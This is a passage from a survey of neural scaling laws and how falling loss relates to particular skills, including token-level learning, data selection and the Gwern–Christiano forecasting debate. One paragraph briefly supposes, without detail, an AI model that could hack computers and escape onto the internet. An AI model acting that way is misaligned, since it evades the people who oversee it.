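The exam improves more gradually because its questions draw on different units. Michaud and colleagues suggest that this is why some benchmark scores rise smoothly and others jump. A score should rise smoothly if the benchmark's questions rely on units spread across the ranking, and jump if they rely on one unit or several of similar rank.

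### Do language models have such units?

Michaud and colleagues looked for signs of units in Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. They recorded every model's loss on each of about 10 million tokens. On most tokens, the loss fell at several model sizes, but on some it dropped at one size and barely changed at the others.

The theory can accommodate gradual improvement if most predictions depend on several units. Michaud and colleagues call such predictions polygenic, after traits that depend on many genes. But we'd also expect gradual improvement if there were no units at all, and they say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. The sharp drops aren't conclusive either, because the team had only one model of each size, so some drops could be due to the random seed.

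They also tried to find the units directly. For each token, they calculated the gradient, the set of slopes that a training step uses to adjust the parameters. If two predictions rely on the same part of the network, their gradients should be similar. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly, and sorted them by gradient into 400 groups. Many of the groups made sense, such as one in which the model was continuing a sequence of numbers.

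If the groups are units, their sizes should follow the power law. Pythia's exponent of 0.083 implies a slope of −1.08 when group size is plotted against rank on logarithmic axes. The team measured −1.24, with an estimated uncertainty of at least 0.2.

This agreement is weak evidence. When the team tested the method on the parity data, where the true slope was −1.4, it gave about −1.1. The slope the theory predicts for language is also unclear, because its α describes the loss above the floor. Pythia's 0.083 is close to the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found for parameters using a formula without a floor. The corrected Chinchilla formula has a floor and an exponent of 0.35, which would imply a slope of −1.35, and the measured slope fits that about equally well.

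The theory fits the Chinchilla exponents poorly. Given the exponent of 0.348 for parameters, it predicts 0.348/1.348, or 0.26, for data, but the fitted value is 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) likewise reports that the quantization model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with training steps. It proposes a "domino" model for networks trained with adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size separately for each parameter. In that model, the time to learn the nth skill grows in proportion to n instead of n^(α+1), so the exponent for steps equals the one for parameters. That prediction is closer to published results, although the paper doesn't present the model as a full description of scaling.

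### Following single tokens through training

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, funded by the Chinese internet company Xiaohongshu. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, they tracked the loss on individual tokens across more than 110 training runs. They followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through training on 300 billion tokens. They also trained a 290-million-parameter model 50 times on 1 to 35 billion tokens, and 60 models of roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens each.

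For every token in a fixed set of held-out text, they fitted an S-shaped curve:

loss = final level + drop × [1 − σ(s × (a − τ))]

Here σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^−z), and a is the number of steps, the amount of data or the size of the model. The constant s sets how sharp the drop is, and the learning time, τ, is the midpoint of the drop.

They then checked whether the timing of the drops was enough to explain the overall curve. They gave every token the same average drop, varying only when each token was learned, and added up the results. This closely reproduced the rate at which the overall loss fell, whether they varied steps, data or model size. Many tokens were learned early and steadily fewer later, roughly following a power law. When the team repeated the test on a 19-million-parameter model with four combinations of training data and tokenizer, the reconstruction accounted for 95.5% to 98.8%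 of the variation in the rate.

More persuasive evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers controlled the difficulty of the data by training a small transformer on arithmetic modulo 23, with expressions of ten different lengths. When every length was equally common, the overall loss fell in nearly a straight line instead of a power law, although the network still learned short expressions first and long ones last. The shape of the curve therefore depended on the mix of easy and hard examples, as the theory requires.

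The team also sped up learning by moving 10% of the training examples from expressions the network had already learned to ones it was about to learn. The network then reached a target loss 2.3 to 5.6 times sooner, with the largest gain late in training. The drops came earlier but were no larger. A similar intervention on ordinary text made loss fall 11% faster.

These results support the idea that the distribution of learning times shapes the loss curve, but they are less informative about how sudden the learning is. Wang and colleagues fitted an S-curve to every token, and a wide S-curve can describe a gradual decline. They don't report what share of tokens is best described by a single step, so learning may be stepwise for most tokens or only for some.

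*Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis*, which tracked tokens through the training of OLMo-2 models, gives reason to doubt that individual tokens are learned in sudden steps. Their loss curves were often noisy and had no obvious common shape, and a power law fitted a substantial fraction of them well. The clean overall power law appeared only after averaging over many tokens. Both studies find that averaging matters, but they differ on the shape of the individual curves. Wang and colleagues have released the loss curves of a million tokens, so other researchers can fit steps and power laws to the same data and compare the fits.

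### Why small models miss rare tasks

In the quantization model, a small network stops learning new units because it runs out of room. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, examined how this happens. They started with simple networks that learned 32 regression tasks at once, where each task involved several features of differing importance. They proved that the best network with room for N features keeps those with the highest utility:

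utility = frequency of the task × importance of the feature

Suppose one task makes up 95% of the training examples and another makes up 5%. In both tasks, the importance of successive features is 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25. The rare task's first feature has a utility of 0.05, which falls between the utilities of the common task's fourth feature (0.059) and fifth feature (0.038). A network with room for four features will therefore use all of them on the common task and learn nothing about the rare one. With room for five, it also learns the rare task's first feature. The smaller network could have learned that feature if it had trained on the rare task alone, so its failure depends on what else is in the data.

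Interference also makes rare tasks harder to learn. Each example of a rare task moves the parameters slightly in a useful direction, but updates from common tasks can undo this progress before the next example appears. Once a network has learned the common tasks well, their updates become small and stop overwriting the rare task. A large network can reach this point because it has enough capacity for the common tasks.

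Huang and colleagues tested this by withholding a rare task for many steps, 1,280 in one case, and then presenting the missed examples all at once. The total number of examples stayed the same. Small networks learned a little from each batch but forgot it before the next one, while larger networks kept more and built on it.

The team then trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, into which they inserted examples of two invented tasks. One was to compare two tokens according to an arbitrary ranking of 100 tokens, and the other was modular addition. The frequency of these examples ranged from about 1,000 per training step to one every ten steps. Larger models learned the comparison task at much lower frequencies than smaller ones. The larger models also did well on held-out examples, so they hadn't just memorised the answers.

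Here too, models learned the comparison task less well when the examples came in a batch every 100 steps than when the same total number was spread across every step. The team also measured how much the updates from ordinary text overlapped with the direction that would improve the task, with 0 meaning no overlap. The overlap averaged 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model, though it varied widely from step to step, and was close to zero in the 1-billion-parameter model.

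These experiments give good evidence that size helps models retain rare tasks, although they cover only two invented tasks and fairly small models. They also expose a weakness in the quantization model, in which parameters and data separately limit the number of units learned, because a larger model can learn a task from examples that are too sparse for a smaller one. In the five-unit example, a larger network might learn unit 5,000 with less than 7.3 times the data.

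Huang and colleagues go further and argue that small models would miss part of the data even with unlimited training. In their regression experiments, training ten times longer didn't help. For language models, their argument relies on extending fitted loss laws to infinite data, where they acknowledge the laws may not hold.

### Skills in combination

The five-unit example assumes that a network with all the parts can combine them. Two papers from 2023 address this ability directly.

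Arora and Goyal, in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, take the falling loss as given and work out what it implies. They assume each short piece of text draws on a few randomly chosen skills, such as irony, a point of grammar and knowledge of physics. They also assume the loss above the floor shows up as wrong answers to simple questions about the text.

Suppose that a model makes a mistake on 10% of these pieces. If we join the pieces into random pairs, it makes a mistake on at most 20% of the pairs. If the loss above the floor then halves, the model makes a mistake on only 5% of single pieces and at most 10% of pairs. It now handles pairs as well as it used to handle single pieces, although each pair draws on twice as many skills. Arora and Goyal can extend this result from pieces of text to combinations of skills because the skills are distributed randomly over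 the text. Each halving of the loss above the floor doubles the number of skills that the model can combine at a given level of competence. Each halving takes about 50 times the compute, according to the corrected Chinchilla formula.

The theory also implies that models can combine skills in ways that were not in their training data. With 10,000 skills, there are about 4 × 10¹⁴ possible sets of four, roughly 27 times the number of tokens that Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model. A model that is competent on most of these sets can't have been trained on all of them.

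The argument's conclusions are about averages, so a model could fail at everything to do with tax law and still fit the theory, as long as tax law is a small enough part of the text. The argument also assumes that text combines skills at random, which is doubtful because real text tends to use certain skills together.

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues trained small image generators on pictures of simple objects that varied in shape, colour and size, leaving out some combinations. They then tested whether the generators could produce the missing combinations. This ability rose suddenly during training, and combinations involving rarer attributes took many more training steps to learn.

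Their explanation is that the success rate on a whole task depends on the product of the success rates on its parts. This is the same arithmetic as in scoring long answers, with attributes in place of tokens. Multiplication makes the rise steeper only when several parts are improving at once. If four of five parts already work almost every time, the success rate on the whole task closely tracks the rate on the fifth. In the five-unit example, the jump is sudden because the theory treats the last unit as all-or-nothing.

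| Account | Main assumptions | When a combined skill arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Michaud and colleagues | Units are all-or-nothing, and networks learn the most common first | When the network learns the rarest unit the skill needs |
| Arora and Goyal | Text combines skills at random, and errors fall in line with the reducible loss | Gradually, on average, with larger combinations needing a lower loss |
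| Okawa and colleagues | Parts can improve gradually, and their success rates multiply | Once all the parts are reliable, with a steep rise if they improve together |

The predictions differ on whether a model first learns a task that combines two rare skills or one that combines six common ones. In the quantization model, the six-skill task comes first, because even its rarest skill is fairly common. Arora and Goyal's averages depend on the number of skills, which favours the two-skill task. If success rates multiply, either task could come first, depending on how reliable the model is at each skill at the time.

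### Can anyone identify the units?

Theories without discrete units can also produce a smooth power law, so the power law alone is not evidence for such units. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) derives one by combining the standard loss with the formula that turns a network's output into probabilities. When one answer should receive nearly all the probability, the loss and the updates both shrink as power laws. The loss then falls with training time as a power law with an exponent of 1/3, regardless of many other details. This can't be the whole explanation for every network, since Wang and colleagues changed the shape of a loss curve by changing only the mix of arithmetic problems.

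In another group of theories, a network approximates a smooth surface more and more finely, without steps. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, argues that this account and the quantization model could each be right for different data. Brill uses percolation theory, the mathematics of how randomly linked points form clusters. Depending on how the points are linked, a dataset consists mainly of one connected surface or of many separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law. In the second case, the clusters correspond to the quantization model's units.

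To decide between these possibilities for language, researchers would have to identify units independently of the loss curves, and this is the quantization model's greatest difficulty. Otherwise, a supporter can fit either result to the model by saying that a token depends on one unit if its loss drops suddenly and on many if it falls gradually. Sorting tokens by gradient doesn't solve this problem, because the method always produces groups, the researchers choose how many, and it works only for skills the model already has.

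A stricter test would be to define a skill in advance, count how often the training text requires it, and use the count to predict which models will learn it. Michaud and colleagues suggest that developers could forecast new capabilities this way. Huang and colleagues could control the count because they had invented the tasks and inserted the examples. Counting how often ordinary text requires a skill is much harder, because the skill can appear in many forms. A model might learn to compare numbers from sports results, price lists or a sentence about which of two rivers is longer.

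## Is there a direct correspondence between training inputs and particular skills?

Particular skills correspond to some extent to the training data, but not to the amount of compute. A model trained with 6 × 10²¹ operations can get half the questions right on the MMLU exam or barely beat guessing, depending on the text it trains on. Developers can choose data to favour a skill, and researchers can trace some facts a model states back to training documents that contain them. Predicting which skills a planned training run will produce is much harder.

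### The argument that there is none

The case against any correspondence starts from how training works:

1. Training has one general objective. Every training step lowers the loss on a batch of text, whatever the text is about.
2. Nobody assigns a training step, a document or a unit of compute to a skill.
3. The optimiser moves the parameters in whatever direction lowers the loss. It has no separate target for arithmetic or French grammar.
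4. Skills therefore depend on the progress of training as a whole, and nobody can tell from the inputs which skill will come next.

CSET makes a similar point by comparing neural networks with cars. Engineers design each part of a car for a purpose, so someone who knows the parts can explain what the car does. In a neural network, people design only the structure and the training algorithm, and what a new model can do is "discovered, not designed". People can still be discovering a model's abilities long after training. For example, researchers found that models did much better at mathematics when a user asked them to think step by step, which required no further training.

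A single training step on a French recipe that halves the quantities can adjust parameters the model uses for French, cooking and division, so there is no sensible way to split that step's compute among the three skills.

But the conclusion doesn't follow. Nobody labels a document "Dante's birthplace", yet a model that trains on no text about Dante will struggle to say where he was born. The optimiser lowers the loss on the text it receives, so the mix of text determines which skills it helps to learn. The quantization model even derives the order of learning from how often each unit is needed to predict the text. The argument shows that developers can train a model without knowing which inputs lead to which skills. Most of the dispute is instead about whether they could work this out in advance.

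### A forecaster who can only extend a line

The best-known version of the argument comes from the writer Gwern, in a 2021 online debate about how abruptly AI would advance. Another participant had plotted the best results on Penn Treebank, a standard test for language models, and concluded that GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the trend. Gwern replied that GPT-3's place on the trend had nothing to do with why it mattered. The chart measured bits per character, which is the loss in different units, and you can't tell from those values that a model at 0.80 will be useful while one at 0.90 is largely useless.

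Gwern then imagined questioning someone who forecasts AI by extending that line. The forecaster doesn't know at what loss a model could hack computers and escape onto the internet, which capability will emerge next, how large a model must be to learn from a few examples, or how much economic value a further drop of 0.01 would bring. The forecaster can say only how much processor time that drop would take. When Gwern asks what the analysis shows about safety or the economy, the forecaster tentatively answers that lines go straight.

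Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could destroy humanity, sided with Gwern. He said that someone who had watched AI develop on a few other planets could have used the smooth trends to predict when the important abilities would appear. On this view, loss and skills do correspond, but people can only learn how by watching AI develop, and they have only one history to learn from.

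Yudkowsky returned to the point in November 2026, when OpenAI published a graph of its base models' loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes his comment that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted" which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. If the comment is taken literally, a single successful forecast would refute it. Meta's Llama Team, for instance, had fitted a curve that converts loss into accuracy on a benchmark. But somebody has to choose the benchmark before fitting such a curve, so the curve doesn't answer Gwern's question about which capability comes next.

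### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, argued in the same debate that AI progress mostly follows trends. He was willing to use those trends to predict benchmark scores, the jobs AI would do and how much people would pay for it. If Yudkowsky thought these were the wrong things to measure, Christiano wanted him to propose others. Otherwise, each side could keep finding support for its own view in events after they happened.

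Other participants argued that most measurable skills do improve steadily as the loss falls. One cited Google's study of an early chatbot, in which people judged whether its replies were sensible and specific. Those ratings improved almost in a straight line as perplexity fell. The commenter conceded that arithmetic might be an exception, but expected exceptions to be uncommon and challenged the other side to name a measurable skill that would improve suddenly.

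Another participant compared falling loss with the growing number of transistors on a chip. Nobody could have used that trend to predict the transistor density at which the iPhone would appear, but people could correctly predict from it that computers would become much more powerful.

These are good replies to anyone who thinks the loss is uninformative, but weaker ones to Gwern. The chatbot ratings cover a broad quality that researchers were already measuring, and even in the transistor comparison, the trend doesn't identify the inventions.

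Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one specific disagreement. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced systems that had reached it. This favours Yudkowsky, but only by a factor of about two, because both had thought it unlikely. Christiano had also warned that theorem proving offered hardly any benchmarks to extrapolate from, so the result is a poor test of how well extrapolation works where good data exist. It does illustrate Gwern's complaint that the skills people care about may have no trend line.

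### Could the scaling hypothesis be proved wrong?

The philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin see this gap as a flaw in the scaling hypothesis itself. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (2024) distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. The weak version is that loss on unseen data falls as a power law in compute. Observations could refute it, for instance if the loss stopped falling, but Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider it uninteresting on its own because people care about loss only for its connection with abilities.

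The strong version is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that no observation could refute this, because it leaves open which abilities will emerge and when. A supporter can count almost any new ability in a larger model as a success and, if none appears, can say that the next model will have one.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that predicting the next token well requires understanding the reality that produced it. If he was right, we should expect models to gain new abilities as their predictions improve, but we can't tell from his argument which abilities will come first. A model could lower its loss by learning more about chemistry or more about detective stories.

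The objection succeeds against the strong version because the philosophers' definition of it includes unpredictability. It doesn't apply to a forecast that specifies a test, a score and an amount of compute. The philosophers themselves recommend such forecasts, and want researchers to register their hypotheses before running an experiment.

Human scores on different reasoning tests tend to rise and fall together, which is one reason to think the tests measure a common ability. They also point out that nobody has shown that the same tests measure the same thing in a language model. Registration wouldn't solve this problem, because a forecaster might predict a model's exam score exactly and still be wrong about what else the model can do.

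### Facts

The correspondence is closest for single facts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were 10,000. On average, accuracy rose by about ten percentage points with each tenfold increase in documents.

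Difficulty doesn't seem to explain why models do worse on questions about rare facts. The team tested people on a similar set of questions with the relevant text in front of them, and people did best on the questions about rare facts.

In a more convincing test, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, once on a full web dataset and once without the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. The second model was much less accurate on the sampled questions that had many relevant documents in the full dataset. Deleting the documents removed about 30% of the data, so the second model also trained for fewer steps, but this made it only slightly worse overall. The large drop in accuracy is therefore good evidence that the model learned the facts from those documents.

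Even so, the document count predicts only how likely a model is to answer correctly. BLOOM still missed nearly half the questions that had 10,000 documents counted as relevant. This is partly because the count is crude. In a sample of the counted documents, only about 60% were relevant to the question, and only 33% contained enough information to answer it. Accuracy also depends on model size. On facts with more than 100,000 documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest, which had 560 million parameters.

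Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would need to be to do well on rare facts. They give one quadrillion parameters in one place and more than one quintillion in another. These figures are respectively thousands and millions of times the size of the largest model they tested, so neither is a reliable forecast. Instead of building a larger model, a developer can give the model a relevant passage along with the question, which greatly improved accuracy on rare facts.

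### Procedures

Reasoning is less closely tied to individual documents. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They used influence functions, which estimate how much the probability of an answer would change if one training document were given slightly more weight. For each model, they calculated the influence of 5 million documents on answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones.

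The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger model, which got harder questions. On the mathematical questions, the researchers found the answer in those documents only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one.

The most influential documents often contained a method instead. One task was to find the slope of a line through two points, which is (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). Documents that gave this procedure as a formula or computer code were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers.

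A developer who wants a model to calculate slopes therefore doesn't need text that covers every pair of points. But the documents that influenced slope questions were mostly different from those that influenced other kinds of mathematics, so the study didn't find a set of texts that produces reasoning in general. Code came closest, because it was unusually influential in all the tasks. But it was also over-represented among the documents that made correct reasoning less likely, so adding more code isn't a reliable way to improve reasoning.

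Ruis and colleagues' evidence is weaker than the evidence from Kandpal's deletion experiment because they estimated the influence of pretraining documents without retraining the models. They also examined only a sample of the pretraining data, so they could have missed more influential documents containing the answers. They consider this unlikely because the sample included documents with the results of many of the arithmetic steps, and these had little influence.

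### The same compute with different text

If a model's skills depend on its training text, developers should be able to steer those skills by choosing the text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study from Apple, tested this with ten benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers ranked web documents by their similarity to its training examples and kept the top tenth of the text. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens from that selection. Every model used the same compute, about 6 × 10²¹ operations.

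The table shows accuracy on three of the benchmarks. TriviaQA consists of trivia questions without answer options, while guessing would score 25% on the other two.

| Benchmark used to choose the text | HellaSwag | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 61.5% | 28.7% | 15.6% |
| MMLU | 50.8% | 53.0% | 25.3% |
| TriviaQA | 50.4% | 42.2% | 48.8% |
| All ten together | 59.9% | 48.9% | 40.4% |

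On each of the ten benchmarks, the model trained on text chosen for that benchmark came first or tied for first. The researchers chose the text using only each benchmark's training examples, and removing web pages that overlapped with the test questions made almost no difference. This is strong evidence that training inputs have some connection with particular skills.

Some skills were much easier to target than others. In a separate comparison, the researchers chose text for all ten benchmarks together and measured how much compute this saved over unselected text. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, a model trained on the chosen text needed about a tenth of the compute to reach the same score. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun such as "it" refers to, it needed more than half the compute. This may be because science knowledge is concentrated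 in recognisable documents, whereas almost any text gives some practice with pronouns.

The effect of a text is still hard to guess from its subject. Training on web pages chosen to resemble Wikipedia gave an average score of 55.9% on the ten benchmarks, about the same as training on unselected pages. Pages chosen to resemble a collection of mathematics problems raised the average to 60.4%, even though most of the benchmarks test general knowledge, common sense or language.

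Different texts can also produce much the same skills. Two selection methods whose chosen documents overlapped by only 32% produced models with nearly identical average scores, while two with a 47% overlap produced models with different strengths. So developers can learn by experiment which text tends to improve a skill, but they can't assume that each document contributes a fixed amount to one skill.

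### Parameters and tokens

The best split between model size and training data also depends on the skill. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, trained models at nine levels of compute, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations. At each level they varied the number of parameters and tokens, and looked for the model with the lowest loss on the correct answers to knowledge questions and the model with the lowest loss on code. The best models for knowledge questions were larger and trained on fewer tokens than the best models for general text, while the best models for code were smaller and trained on more tokens.

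This might have happened because about 58% of the training text was rich in facts and only 20% was code. To test this, the researchers varied both shares at the smallest level of compute. Increasing the share of either type of text raised the best model size for the corresponding skill. But when they compared the two skills at the same share of relevant text, the best model size was still larger for knowledge than for code.

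Facts may be harder to compress than rules. Knowing the capital of Peru doesn't help anyone work out the capital of Chad, so each fact has to be stored separately, whereas one rule of a programming language applies to many programs.

Changing the training text could also matter more than adding compute. Raising the share of code lowered the loss on code by more than moving to the next compute level with the original mix did. A forecast of a model's coding ability based only on total compute would not account for this effect.

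Developers can use the result to tilt a model towards facts or code, but not to work out how many parameters a given skill requires. Roberts and colleagues treat code as a stand-in for reasoning, which is questionable because other kinds of reasoning may scale differently. They also measured the loss on existing code, not how often the models could write a working program. They varied the mix only at the smallest level of compute, so the difference between facts and code at equal shares might change in larger models.

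### Which skill comes next?

The boldest claim in the no-correspondence argument is that nobody can predict which skill a model will learn next. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this on 91 small tasks, such as copying a word, changing "run" to "running" or naming a country's capital. They followed ten open models, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, through up to the first trillion tokens of training. For each task, they recorded when each model first got more than 80% of the answers right.

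Different models learned the skills in a similar order. Copying came early, followed by simple changes to words, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, with multi-step arithmetic among the last. The rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 and was never below 0.64. At that average, someone who uses one model's order to guess which of two tasks another model will learn first should be right about four times in five.

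The order might be stable because some tasks are inherently easier for networks, or because developers train them on similar text. Kandpal and colleagues found that largely the same facts were common or rare in five text collections gathered in different ways. Yet the order was also similar (a correlation of 0.87) in two models with very different training mixes, one of them heavy in code. Similar training text may therefore be only part of the explanation.

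Liu and colleagues also built some tasks by combining others, such as changing "run" to "RUNNING". In 54 of 76 cases, models learned the combined task no earlier than its parts. But they learned it before one part in 19 cases and before both in three, so forecasters can't rely on that order.

These results contradict the claim that the next skill is always unpredictable. They don't help much with the skills Gwern asked about, because the researchers chose tasks that small models would eventually learn. Knowing the order also isn't enough to predict when a model will learn a task, since the models learned the same task at quite different points in training. The orders agreed much less when the researchers counted a task as learned once a model reached a set fraction of its own best score.

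Researchers have had some success in predicting whole learning curves. For each task, they used prompts that a model answered correctly to extract a list of numbers representing how the model performs the task. They then estimated the learning curve of a combined task from the curves of tasks with similar lists. On average, the estimates accounted for 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. But the method needs a model that can already do the task, so it can only reconstruct a learning curve afterwards.

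*Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control* (2026) tests whether a developer can record the path one model took to acquire its skills and replay it, so that a new model reaches those skills with less training.

### How much correspondence is there?

We can apply this evidence to Gwern's question about hacking. A developer with access to the training data could count the documents about software vulnerabilities. Judging by the deletion and selection experiments, removing those documents should make the model worse at finding vulnerabilities, and adding similar ones should make it better. The model should also learn to read simple code before it learns to find subtle flaws.

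None of this would let the developer predict the loss at which the model could break into a network. A break-in takes many steps, and the developer would need to know which skills each step requires and how reliable the model must be at each skill. Some of those skills, such as noticing that a plan has failed and trying another, don't come from an easily recognised set of documents. A document count also doesn't translate directly into reliability, even for single facts, as the trivia results show.

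The correspondence between training inputs and skills is strong for common facts and for tests with many sample questions. It is looser for simple procedures, where many different texts can support the same method, and for the order in which models learn basic skills. For long tasks that combine many skills, nobody has shown that we can predict from the training data when a model will succeed. Gwern and Yudkowsky were right about the tasks that worried them most, but the general claim that training inputs don't correspond to skills is false.

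## Do models with the same loss have the same skills?

Models with the same loss have nearly the same skills if developers train them on the same text, with the same tokenizer and network design, and test them before post-training. Under those conditions, model size and length of training seem to affect skills mainly through their effect on loss. But developers rarely keep all these conditions the same. Two commercial models can have almost equal pretraining loss and very different abilities, because reinforcement learning and long reasoning improve a model's answers without lowering the loss of its base model.

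### One curve for models of different sizes

Models can reach the same loss with different combinations of size, training data and compute. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with 20 billion parameters could match its loss by training on about 16 trillion tokens, which would take 3.3 times as much compute.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and gave every copy twelve tests, including trivia, reading comprehension, exams and mathematical word problems. Then they plotted the scores against training loss to see whether models with the same loss had the same skills.

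The points for all three model sizes fell on the same curve of score against loss. On eight of the tests, the rank correlation between loss and score was between −0.95 and −1, where −1 would mean that every drop in loss came with a higher score.

Most of these copies came from the middle of a run, when the learning rate is still high. So the team also trained 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, and gave each a learning-rate schedule that matched the length of its run. Their final scores largely fell on common curves too, as did most of the scores the team read off published charts for Meta's LLaMA models. The exception was the largest LLaMA model, which did worse during the first tenth of its training than smaller models with the same loss.

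The overall loss predicted test scores in both English and Chinese, even though it is an average over all the training text, so one model could reach a given loss by predicting English better and another by predicting Chinese better. A likely explanation is that models trained on the same text learn much the same things in much the same order, and the loss shows how far each has got.

The match is probably not exact. Roberts and colleagues found that, for a fixed amount of compute, the best model size is larger for knowledge questions than for code. So if a larger and a smaller model reach the same general loss with the same compute, we should expect the larger one to be somewhat better at facts and the smaller one at code. Du and colleagues' twelve tests didn't include any code, so they couldn't have shown the smaller models' advantage there.

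### A threshold in the loss

The other four tests were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. At all three model sizes, scores on these tests stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually.

Du and colleagues think scores on the four tests stay flat at first because those tests are harder. The format of the tests doesn't explain the flat stretch, since scores on RACE, a reading test with multiple-choice exam questions like those in MMLU, improved from the start.

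All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the threshold either. The team rescored the two exams by the probability the model gave the correct option, and again by the Brier score, where lower is better. Both measures improved markedly once the loss passed the threshold. The Brier score also improved somewhat before that, but this doesn't show that the model was learning answers, because a model can improve its Brier score just by becoming less confident. Suppose a model is always certain of one of four options, chosen at random. Its score is 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, for an average of 1.5. If it learns to spread its probability evenly over the options, its score falls to 0.75, though it still can't identify the right option.

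Du and colleagues propose defining emergent abilities by loss instead of size, as abilities that models with lower loss have and models with higher loss lack. This definition can explain why a small model trained for longer sometimes has a skill that a larger one lacks.

There is less evidence for the threshold than for the common curve. The 28 smaller models all stayed near chance on these four tests, so the evidence for the threshold comes from three long training runs. The value of 2.2 applies only to this text and tokenizer, so we can't compare it with the losses of around 0.9 that OpenAI reports for its models on other text.

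### Equal loss, different networks

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) looked for models with the same loss but different abilities. They used artificial text because they could calculate its lowest possible loss. Some of the text came from randomly generated grammars, and some came from OPT, an open language model that they restricted to its 2,000 most frequent tokens. The lowest possible loss on the OPT text was 1.865.

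The team trained networks to fill in missing words until their loss was close to this floor. They then adapted each network to another task, such as judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. In some tests they trained the whole network further, and in others they trained only a simple classifier on the network's hidden states.

Networks with practically the same loss did not do equally well on new tasks. Accuracy on these tasks kept rising when pretraining continued after the loss had levelled off, and larger networks did better than smaller ones with practically the same loss. Adding a training objective designed to spoil performance on the new tasks did so without making the loss worse.

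Models with the same loss can have different skills because loss depends only on the probabilities a network outputs. A network whose hidden state was just a table of the correct probabilities for the missing word would have the lowest possible loss. But a classifier trained on that table did worse than one trained on the hidden states of an ordinary network, which hold more usable information about the sentence.

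Many settings of the parameters can produce the lowest loss, then, and training somehow tends to find the useful ones. Liu and colleagues explain this by the shape of the loss around each setting. Every training step uses a different batch, so the parameters keep jittering even after the average loss stops falling. Close to a minimum, moving a distance θ in one direction raises the loss by about ½hθ², where h is the curvature in that direction. If the jitter has a typical size σ in every direction, it raises the loss on average by about

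½σ² × (h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + …)

Where the sum of the curvatures is small, the minimum is flat and the jitter raises the loss only slightly. The noise in training gradually pushes the parameters towards flat minima. Liu and colleagues proved that standard training prefers flatter minima once the loss has reached its minimum, and in their experiments the networks at flatter minima did better on the new tasks. It is less clear why flatness should help, and they proved a connection only for a simplified artificial language of matching brackets.

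These results are compatible with the common curve that Du and colleagues found, because the two teams studied different conditions. Liu and colleagues' networks had nearly reached the minimum possible loss, so other differences stood out. Large language models have not reached that minimum, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reaching it on real text was computationally infeasible. Their experiments show that models with equal loss can differ in skill, but give only weak evidence of how much they differ in practice.

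Network design may matter more in ordinary training. Liu and colleagues cite work by Tay and colleagues in which a deep, narrow transformer did better on other tasks than a shallow, wide one with the same loss. Du and colleagues kept the design fixed, so their curve can't rule this out.

### Better data and better methods

Developers also change their training text from year to year, which makes losses hard to compare. Testing every model on the same text helps, but it favors models trained on similar text.

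Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, therefore compared models by their test scores. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took an openly published training recipe and text collection. The recipe covered the network's design, the optimiser and the training settings. They then trained small models with combinations of recipes and texts from different years to see, for example, how well the 2019 recipe worked with 2025 text.

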